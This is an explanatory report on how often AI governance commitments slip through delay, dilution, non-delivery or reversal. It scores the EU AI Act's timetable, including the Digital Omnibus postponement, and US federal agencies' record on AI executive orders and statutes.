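# How often AI governance commitments slip, and what planners should assume

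## What counts as a slipped commitment?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, government actions and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it begins as a promise. A parliament passes a law that will bind companies two years later, a president gives an agency a few months to write guidance, or a company announces that it will test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Some of these promises are kept on time, but others are kept late, kept only in a weaker form, or never kept.

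The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a survey of government policy, found some form of commitment to responsible AI in 128 of 135 governments, and around 200 new frameworks since its first edition. It also found that implementation remains uneven. That is a problem for planners, meaning the ministries, research groups, funders and company safety teams whose plans for reducing the risks of AI depend on a rule being in force by a certain year.

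A *commitment* is a public promise or legal duty of a government, standards body or company to do a stated thing, usually by a stated date. *Slippage* is any shortfall from the original commitment.

### Who makes commitments, and who can change them

A statute is usually the hardest commitment to undo. In the European Union, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to a change. In the United States, the President cannot repeal or amend a statute alone, according to the Congressional Research Service, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*.

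Statutes leave much of the detail to delegated rules, which the executive writes under a power the statute grants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts such rules as "delegated acts". According to the Commission's *Implementing acts*, a delegated act cannot change the essential elements of the law. Parliament and Council generally have two months to object, and they can also revoke the power. Before adopting "implementing acts", which set uniform conditions for carrying out a law, the Commission must usually consult a committee of all the member states.

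A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *Harmonised standards* explains that companies may prove compliance in other ways. Following the standard gives them legal certainty, because they are then presumed to comply with the law. According to EU guidance quoted in KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, that presumption applies only once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has published a reference to the standard. A legislature can therefore set a date for companies to comply while other bodies control when the standard that would show them how is ready.

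An executive order is a written directive from the US President, and it often gives agencies tasks with deadlines. The President who signed an order can alter it, as can any later President, and Congress can nullify its legal effect if it rests on a power that Congress delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* illustrates how little an order may bind later Presidents. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009.

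Companies also make commitments, either as pledges to a government, such as the voluntary commitments that AI developers made to the White House in 2023, or as their own policies. A government may ask what became of a pledge, but a company policy has no second party to ask. The main examples of such policies are frontier safety frameworks, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some have included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the company cannot make the risks acceptable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats pledges and policies together as the weakest institutional design it compares, because the companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition, and revise the commitments unilaterally.

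### From promise to effect

A law goes through several stages before it changes what anyone does, and it can lose time at each of them.

A law starts as a proposal, which binds nobody and may wait a long time. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a US act on AI training for government procurement staff took 445 days from proposal to enactment, and that a provision mentioning AI in weather research took 664. For comparison, GPT-5.1 launched fewer than 100 days after GPT-5. A long wait counts as slippage only if someone had promised a date. If a minister publicly promises a bill by the summer and it comes later, that commitment has slipped.

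Adopting a law fixes its text. The law then enters into force, often within weeks, but those it covers may not have to do anything yet. They must comply from the *application date*, which can be years later. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its original timetable, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, spread application over dates in 2025, 2026 and 2027. The interval gives agencies time to write detailed rules, standards bodies time to write standards, and governments time to appoint regulators.

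Enforcement, when a regulator can investigate and punish, follows application and may start later. The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models (those able to perform many different tasks, such as large language models) began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported. The gap was deliberate, but a planner who read only the application date would have expected fines a year too early.

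The last stage is compliance, and a commitment can reach it on time and still have little effect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023, and the average was 53%. The average was 17% for the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies disclose, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would score badly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for laws, treating legal force separately from clarity, resources and implementation.

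A delay at one stage tends to change the date of the next. The AI Act entered into force on schedule, but technical standards and national authorities were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites these delays as the reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety components of regulated products.

### Four ways to slip

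Suppose, for example, a parliament adopts a Hiring Software Act. From month 24 after adoption, any employer that uses AI to screen job applicants must pay an outside auditor to test the software for bias once a year. The Act also requires the labour ministry to name a regulator by month 6, publish a guide for auditors by month 12 and review the whole law by month 60.

The ministry names the regulator on time, but month 12 passes with no guide and no new date for one. This is *non-delivery*. If the ministry published the guide in month 20, the case would become one of lateness, so a score means little without the date it was assigned.

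Employers complain that they cannot prepare without the guide, and in month 21 parliament moves the application date to month 36. This is *delay*, which means that what was promised arrives, or is rescheduled to arrive, after its original date.

The same amendment lets employers use their own staff instead of an outside auditor and exempts small firms altogether. This is *dilution*, where a commitment takes effect with weaker duties, narrower scope or softer penalties than the legislature first adopted. Changing a few words can be enough to dilute a commitment. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but since the 2026 amendment they must "take measures to support" its development, without having to guarantee a specific level.

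*Reversal* is the repeal or withdrawal of a commitment already in force or formally adopted. If audits under the Act begin in month 36 and a new majority repeals it in month 45, that is a reversal. Repeal in month 30, before any audits, would also count because the Act would already have been adopted.

For delay there is a simple measure, the *schedule ratio*:

$$\text{schedule ratio} = \frac{\text{actual or newly scheduled time from adoption to application}}{\text{time first planned}} = \frac{36}{24} = 1.5$$

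The idea comes from the study of construction projects. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) defines schedule overrun as actual time minus estimated time, divided by estimated time. For the Hiring Software Act that gives 0.5, or 50%, and the schedule ratio is always the overrun plus one. A ratio makes short and long timetables comparable: twelve extra months on a 24-month plan is a ratio of 1.5, while the same delay on a six-month plan is a ratio of 3. But the ratio doesn't measure dilution (the audits that began in month 36 were not the audits of the original Act), and it can't be calculated for a commitment that is never met.

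A ratio that uses a newly scheduled date is also provisional, because the new date may slip too. Studies of large projects have the same problem with unfinished work. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) covers three storage facilities that had no final cost yet, and it uses the latest estimate for a facility if it was at least 75% complete. The paper warns that this may make forecasts too low. That warning applies more strongly to a postponed law, because it has no percentage of completion to check.

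### Base rates and reference classes

A *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone judged comparable.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that illustrates both. Kahneman belonged to a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled, when asked, how similar teams had fared from a similar stage. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert saw no reason to think the current team was better. The team took eight years to finish, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

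The similar teams were the reference class. Their base rate for never finishing was 40%, and those that did finish took seven to ten years. A planner needs to know both the chance that a promised rule never arrives and how long it takes if it does. An average delay calculated only from the rules that arrived leaves out the risk that a rule never arrives. Measured against the team's own guesses, eight years is a schedule ratio of 3.2 to 5.3.

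Choosing the reference class is a matter of judgment. Flyvbjerg asks for one broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable, but meeting one demand makes it harder to meet the other. The Hiring Software Act belongs to several classes: all statutes, AI statutes, labour laws of the same parliament, and laws whose supporting guidance was late. Each may give a different base rate. The last class is the most similar to the case but probably has the fewest members.

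### How the scoring works

The baseline for every commitment is the first adopted text and date, regardless of later changes. Experience with public spending shows why the original baseline matters. *Information Technology* (2008), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined "rebaselining", the practice of giving a project new cost and schedule goals. From a random sample of 180 projects, GAO estimated that 48% of the federal government's major IT projects had been rebaselined, about half of those more than once. Rebaselining can be entirely proper, but it can also mask delay. In defence programmes, each new baseline reset the measured cost growth to zero, until Congress required the Pentagon to report against the original baseline as well as the current one. Measuring an AI law only against its latest timetable would similarly hide earlier delays.

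A base rate requires counting kept commitments as well as broken ones. Missed deadlines make news more readily than met ones, so a list drawn from the news would overstate the failure rate. GAO's follow-up on its rebaselining recommendations is a fair model. GAO made 25 recommendations, one for each of 25 bodies, and lists every one with its outcome, showing that 22 were implemented and three were not.

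A commitment that has not fallen due by the cut-off of early December 2026 is undecided and stays out of the share. A duty originally due in 2027 is therefore undecided, but one first due in August 2026 and since moved to 2027 has slipped. The Hiring Software Act would score as follows at month 30.

| Commitment | As first adopted | Position at month 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a regulator | Month 6 | Named on time | Kept |
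| Publish a guide for auditors | Month 12 | No guide, no new date | Non-delivery |
| Yearly outside audits | From month 24 | In-house audits from month 36 | Delay and dilution |
| Review the law | Month 60 | Not yet due | Undecided |

The audit duty has slipped in two ways but is one commitment, so two of the three decided commitments have slipped, or 67%. Treating the undecided review as kept would lower the rate to 50%. Because many AI laws are still new, how undecided commitments are counted makes a large difference.

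Some readers will think these rules are unfair to legislators. The parliament in the example acted within its powers when it moved the date, it debated the change openly, and employers had a real grievance. But a commitment can slip without anyone being in breach. A *breach* is the violation of a duty that applies at the time. The ministry is in breach because it still owes the guide that was due in month 12. Nobody has breached the audit duty, because parliament moved the date lawfully and an employer without an audit in month 30 is obeying the current law.

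Owners of large transport projects have made a similar objection. They wanted the cost of changes that politicians had approved to be left out of the overrun. In *Megaprojects and Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) still measured overruns from the estimate at the time of the decision to build. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) defends that method on the grounds that the people who decided had only the first estimate to go on, and that legislators and citizens are entitled to know how uncertain it was, whatever caused the later increase. GAO's survey also supports this approach. The most common reasons for rebaselining were changes in a project's requirements, objectives or scope (55%) and changes in funding (44%). These are ordinary and often sensible reasons, but the US Coast Guard's Rescue 21 system was still expected to be five years late.

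A planner is in the same position as those first decision makers. Someone who relied on outside audits from month 24 has none in month 30, even if the amendment was properly made. Scoring a commitment as slipped doesn't mean that anyone is to blame or that the change was unwise. A postponed law may be a better law, and a duty that parliament softened may have been unworkable as first written. The planner needs to know how well the first text and the first date predicted what happened.

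## Has the EU AI Act kept to its timetable?

Parts of the EU AI Act began to apply on their original dates, but the most demanding part did not. Bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, and most transparency duties in August 2026. The first duties on high-risk systems were also due in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days before the deadline moved them to December 2027.

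The Act regulates AI according to its risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law prohibits practices that clearly threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights, such as social scoring. High-risk systems remain legal but must meet heavy obligations. They include listed uses, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams, and safety components in regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. These two high-risk groups have had different application dates from the start.

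### The first dates and what happened

The original Article 113, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, set the main application dates. Other articles gave the Commission and the member states deadlines for the documents and offices that companies would need in order to comply. The deadline for standards came from a separate Commission request.

| Commitment | First date | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
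|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Applied on that date | Kept |
| AI literacy duty | 2 February 2025 | Applied on that date, softened in July 2026 | Dilution |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 | Delay |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 | Delay |
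| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applied on that date | Kept |
| Authorities in every member state | 2 August 2025 | Not all in place on that date | Delay |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Not ready on that date | Delay |
| Template for monitoring systems after sale | 2 February 2026 | Voluntary template due by 2 September 2027 | Delay and dilution |
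| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Applied on that date | Kept |
| Marking by content generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2026 | Delay |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Began on that date | Kept |
| A regulatory sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 August 2027 | Delay |
| Duties on listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 | Delay |
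| Duties on high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 | Undecided |

The EU kept four of the thirteen commitments that had fallen due. This count excludes the table's last row, although legislators have already moved its date. Other ways of counting change the result somewhat. Treating the marking rule as part of the transparency duties gives three of twelve, and counting the literacy duty as kept because it started on time gives five of thirteen. The table leaves out many smaller tasks.

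Commitments that somebody had to write or set up slipped more often than rules that only had to take effect on a set date. Six of the thirteen were of the first kind: the standards, the code, the authorities, the guidelines, the template and the sandboxes. All six were late. The other seven were rules, and four of their dates held.

Several of the Act's dates held. The Commission's page puts the first eight prohibitions in February 2025. Its guidelines on interpreting them came out on 4 February, two days after the bans took effect. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date for the chapters on general-purpose models, governance and penalties. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, and that the transparency rules took effect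 the same day. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, had warned banks in June that the transparency rules were not being delayed, and that banks using chatbots would have to tell their customers from August.

The one exception among the transparency duties was the requirement that providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text mark the output as artificial. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That is 28 months after the Act entered into force instead of 24, a schedule ratio of 1.17.

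### How the standards ran late

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. The Act did not yet exist, and the request covered the technical areas of the proposal, according to the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. The experts therefore began writing standards while legislators were still changing the law's text.

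The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for drafting the technical standards that support the Act. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed that too, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two shortcuts. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish the six most delayed drafts before the wider working groups saw them for final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, where national members and other interested parties can comment, the bodies would skip the formal vote, and comments from the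 enquiry would go into the next version of the standard.

These shortcuts save months, but a standard may now take legal effect with known objections left for a later edition. The bodies stress that the enquiry remains open to everyone, but outside concern about openness has continued. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent.

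The first finished standard was EN 18286, on quality management. It supports Article 17 of the Act and had been published by 24 July 2026, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and some accounts mistakenly give that month as its publication date.

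EN 18286 covers how a company should organise itself. Other standards cover most of what the AI system itself must achieve, and those are not finished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the drafts still in development in July, including those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality. In October the other standards were still in development, and CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several would arrive only by April 2027.

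The schedule ratio can also be calculated for standards, counting from the Commission's request. The Commission first allowed 23 months. EN 18286 took 38 months to publication, a ratio of 1.65, and a standard published in April 2027 would have taken 47 months, a ratio of about 2. EN 18286 was fifteen months late against the original deadline, but only eleven against the extended deadline of August 2025.

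As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. This does not count as slippage because nobody had promised a date, but it leaves companies that develop large language models with no such standard to follow and no date by which to expect one.

The Commission has also proposed changes to the standards system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported in October that the proposals would speed up the system and give smaller companies more say. Parliament and Council still have to approve them, so they are unlikely to help with drafts due in April 2027.

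### How a missing standard became a reason to postpone the law

A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gives a presumption of conformity only after it is cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law and only then submits it for citation. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

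The Act requires a company that sells CV-sorting software to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. "Appropriate" is open to interpretation. If a cited standard covers accuracy, the company can run the tests it sets out, and a regulator who disagrees with the result has to overcome the presumption that the software complies. Without such a standard, the company must decide which tests are enough, and may find out it was wrong only when a regulator investigates.

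Without a standard, makers of regulated products can also lose access to a cheaper procedure. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, in the text on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may use that option only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI requirements, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. If neither is available, the manufacturer has to pay an outside body, and the national arrangements for approving such bodies were also late.

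The missing standards and authorities did not make postponement legally necessary. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the original Article 113 did not make any application date depend on them. Legislators moved the dates because of cost. According to the recitals (the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law), keeping August 2026 without those standards and authorities would have risked significantly higher compliance costs, which the legislators did not think were justified by keeping the original date.

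The duties on general-purpose models applied on time in August 2025 without any harmonised standard, because companies could use the Code of Practice instead. That weakens the argument that duties cannot start until the standards exist. The comparison with high-risk systems is imperfect, since far fewer companies develop general-purpose models than sell or use high-risk systems, and the Commission can deal with those developers directly. But it suggests that an adequate substitute, ready in time, might have allowed at least some of the high-risk duties to apply in August 2026 as planned.

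### The code, the guidelines and the authorities

The Code of Practice was late too. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Article 56 of the Act required it to be ready by 2 May 2025, 92 days before the duties it explains began to apply. The Commission published it on 10 July, 69 days late, which left companies about three weeks to read the final text before they had to comply.

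The code also has less legal weight than a standard. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research points out that only a standard brings a presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act. The Commission must instead publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

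The Commission was required to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, six months before the listed uses were due to come under the law. A company needs to know whether its product is high-risk before it can decide whether to prepare. The Commission missed the deadline. Legislators later postponed the surrounding provisions but expressly left out Article 6(5), which contains this deadline, so the date never changed and the Commission breached its duty by missing it.

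Member states also had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, including those that approve the outside bodies that test high-risk systems. The European Union's amending regulation acknowledges that these national structures were late. As a stopgap, it allows testing bodies already approved under product laws to assess compliance with the AI requirements for 18 months from 27 July 2026, on certain conditions.

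Each state also had to have at least one *regulatory sandbox* running by August 2026. This is a controlled environment where a company can develop and test an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The deadline is now August 2027, which gives a schedule ratio of 36/24, or 1.5. A company that plans to use a sandbox to prepare for the listed high-risk duties may have only four months between the sandbox opening and those duties taking effect.

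### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. An omnibus is a law that amends several others, in this case the AI Act and the EU's regulations on civil aviation and machinery.

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Under its proposal, the high-risk duties would have started some months after the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and Council made those two deadlines the fixed start dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan around because they don't depend on a further decision. However, the duties will now start on those dates even if the standards are not ready, unless legislators intervene again.

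The Omnibus was itself a little late. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, observers had expected Parliament and Council to reach a deal in late April 2026, but disagreement over the list of regulated products delayed it. A footnote in the official text dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision, which completed adoption, to 29 June. Parliament's own adopted text (European Parliament, 2026) also gives 16 June, but European Parliament Research says both institutions adopted the Omnibus on 29 May. The regulation was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

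Until that last date, the law still required companies to comply from 2 August. Companies that had prepared in good faith had spent money earlier than necessary, and a bet on postponement had proved correct. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, but the law postponing its central duties took about seven months.

The schedule ratios for the two groups of high-risk systems, in months from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, are:

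$$\text{listed uses: } \frac{40}{24} \approx 1.67 \qquad\qquad \text{systems in products: } \frac{48}{36} \approx 1.33$$

Both ratios are provisional. Measuring from the Act's signing in June 2024 changes them little (to 1.62 and 1.32); the choice of original deadline matters more. The original Article 113 gave systems in products until August 2027, which makes their ratio 1.33. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2026 as the initial deadline for both groups, which would incorrectly raise that ratio to 2.

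### What the Omnibus diluted and what it added

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus weakened some duties, including the one on AI literacy. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk. AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation no longer qualifies as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Providers who conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk must still register it, but with less information. The lower cap on fines for small and medium-sized companies now also covers companies slightly above that size.

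A commitment can be both delayed and weakened, as happened with the template for monitoring AI systems after sale. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027.

Machinery is harder to score. The Omnibus removes AI in machines from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does this on time and in full, the main change will be which law contains the rules. If the new requirements are late or weaker, the move will have been a dilution. A new power to limit AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal protection is hard to score for the same reason. The Commission must specify those cases by August 2027 and may not lower the overall level of protection.

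The Omnibus made other parts of the Act stricter. It added a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as those whose providers have not taken reasonable safety measures against foreseeable and reproducible output of this kind. It has applied since 2 December 2026, about five months after adoption, a far shorter interval than for anything legislators postponed.

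The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office gains sole responsibility for many AI systems where the system and its underlying model come from the same corporate group, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, impose fines and order daily penalty payments. The Omnibus was therefore only partly a retreat, and the stronger oversight applies to the companies that matter most to anyone worried about advanced AI.

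### Systems that escape for good

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The original Act had the same exemption, but the postponement moved the cut-off for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so systems for those uses that enter the market between those dates can stay exempt after the duties begin.

Under the original timetable, a credit-scoring system first sold in March 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day on sale. Now its provider can keep selling it after December 2027 without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The Omnibus clarifies that a single unit lawfully on the market before the cut-off exempts later units of the same type and model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

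For those systems, sixteen months of delay can become a permanent exemption, which the schedule ratio of 1.67 does not measure. It is uncertain how many will benefit, because AI products change often and a significant redesign ends the exemption. But a company with a stable product now has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid large changes afterwards.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

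The AI Act sets out what companies must do before and after they sell a system, but it does little to help injured people claim damages. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help them in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm, a link that victims of a complex system may find almost impossible to prove.

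In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. This report does not class the withdrawal as a reversal, because Parliament and Council had never adopted the directive, and the count above excludes it because no one had promised a date for adoption. But a planner who expected EU liability rules to put pressure on AI developers has lost more than one who relied on the high-risk duties, which at least have a new date. EU product liability law, which legislators updated in 2024 to cover software, does only part of what the directive would have done.

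### Did the delay solve the problem or only buy time?

Supporters of the delay argued that without standards, guidelines or a full set of authorities, companies would have had to guess what the law required, and authorities in different countries might have read it differently. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said in remarks quoted in the adamleonsmith newsletter that standards and guidelines had to come before the duties. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, said the delay was meant to give policymakers time to produce those standards and guidelines. Banks welcomed the delay. The European Parliament said in *AI Act* (2026) that the aim was to prevent legal uncertainty, and it approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

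This argument has force because a duty that companies don't understand and no authority is ready to supervise may produce a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. It is strongest for smaller firms, which can't easily afford lawyers to interpret a vague requirement.

Critics disagree about what is wrong. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. In Raposo's view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and postponing those demands leaves them much as they were. If so, companies may raise the same objections again in late 2027. Other critics want the Act enforced as it stands. Civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which also reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI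 and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Whether the delay works depends mainly on when the standards arrive, and there is little time to spare. EN 18286 took about twelve weeks from publication to citation in the Official Journal. If the drafts expected in April 2027 take as long, they will be cited in July, about five months before the law applies to the listed uses. That would be an improvement on August 2026, when no AI Act standard had been cited. But EN 18286 came fifteen months after the original deadline, and a further slip of five months would leave companies no time to use the new standards before the law applies. The Commission is preparing fallback guidelines in case the standards are late again, but its record on guidelines suggests that these may be late too. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due three months before the listed duties apply. If it were as late as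 the Code of Practice was, companies would have about three weeks to use it before then.

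## Do US federal agencies and Congress deliver on AI by the dates they set?

US federal agencies have a mixed record on AI deadlines. In late 2022, researchers could confirm that agencies had met only about a quarter of the requirements in two presidential orders and a statute. Agencies did much better under President Biden's 2023 order, until President Trump revoked it. They did badly under Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Congress rarely sets itself a deadline for passing an AI law, so when its AI bills fail, as most have, it usually hasn't missed one.

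### The 2022 audit

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, audited three sets of instructions from Trump's first term. A 2019 executive order directed agencies to promote AI research and American leadership in AI. A December 2020 order directed them to use AI in a trustworthy way and publish lists of their uses. The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for guidance on buying and using AI and an AI job category in the civil service.

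The Stanford researchers read the three texts line by line and listed each instruction to act, 45 requirements in all. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence on each one. Where an instruction was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

They classed 12 of the requirements (27%) as implemented, 7 (16%) as not implemented by the deadline and 26 (58%) as unknown, although the paper's text counts only 11 as implemented. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), the white paper that first reported the results, also includes the better-known summary that fewer than 40% could be verified.

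Agencies may have done some tasks without anyone outside being able to verify it. For example, the 2019 order told agencies to send a White House committee their yearly plans for AI fellowships, which they could do without leaving a public record. The true rate was 27% if agencies did none of the 26 unknown tasks and 84% if they did all of them, a range too wide to use as a base rate.

The evidence is better for two publication requirements. Agencies with power to regulate AI had until May 2021 to post their plans for doing so. Eighteen months later, only 5 of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues examined had posted one, and the Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. Agencies also had until March 2022 to post a list of their AI uses. Of 220 agencies that the order might cover, 76% had no list. Some of these may not have used AI, but of 49 agencies that an earlier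 study had found using it, 23 (47%) also had no list. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the orders did not make clear exactly which agencies they covered.

Some requirements counted as "implemented" were met late. A report on cloud computing for AI research and a memo on how agencies should regulate AI each came out about 16 months late. Agencies therefore verifiably met fewer than 27% of the requirements by their original dates.

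Agencies did worse on the statute than on the orders, even though the statute was more permanent. They had met none of its four deadlines. One required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021. OMB issued it in March 2024, a schedule ratio of about 4.

GAO, which can question agencies directly, later found similar gaps. In December 2023 it reported that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate entries in their lists of AI uses, and it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Many of these recommendations concerned duties whose deadlines had already passed. GAO recommendations normally have no due date, so leaving one open is not slippage in itself.

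### The Biden order and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Stanford counted 150 requirements in it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) credits it with clearer tasks, responsibilities and timelines than earlier orders. The White House published a list of what agencies had completed.

Twenty-one requirements were due within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, and the White House said all 21 were complete. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, looked for evidence beyond the White House's list. It verified 11 (52%) as fully implemented, judged 8 (38%) to be in progress and could not confirm the other 2 (10%).

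"In progress" covered tasks that were partly done, tasks where the extent of progress was unclear, and tasks that needed continuing work. The State Department, for instance, had started a pilot programme for renewing visas inside the United States, but the order also required it to keep enough visa appointments available for AI experts. The success rate is therefore 52%, 90% or 100%, depending on whether partial progress counts and whether the White House's own claims are accepted.

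Agencies sometimes had good reason not to publish. The Department of Homeland Security gave few details of agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, and even naming the agencies that had not finished could have revealed a weakness. That reason hardly applies to a new AI working group at the Department of Transportation, but Stanford HAI could find no evidence of the group beyond the White House list.

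The confirmed share later rose to 71%. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that 69 requirements were due within 180 days and that the White House claimed to have met them all. The institute confirmed 49. A January 2025 white paper found that agencies had taken significant steps to appoint chief AI officers and publish plans to comply with OMB's guidance.

After the 2022 audit, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates on their AI work, which may have contributed to the improvement. The order's clearer wording probably helped too, but it also made success easier to verify, so some of the apparent improvement may come from better reporting rather than performance.

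Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, Trump ordered a review of all actions that agencies had taken under it, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the text. Tasks finished by then still count as kept, but duties that were meant to continue count as reversals. The most important of these duties for AI safety required developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department on their training and safety tests.

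Several of the order's products outlasted it, at least in part:

- **OMB's guidance.** The Trump administration rescinded the 2024 guidance and replaced it in April 2025. The new version still requires minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" uses of AI, according to the consultancy Software Improvement Group.
- **The AI Safety Institute.** The Commerce Department set up this testing body alongside the order. It continues as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a new name that drops the word "safety".
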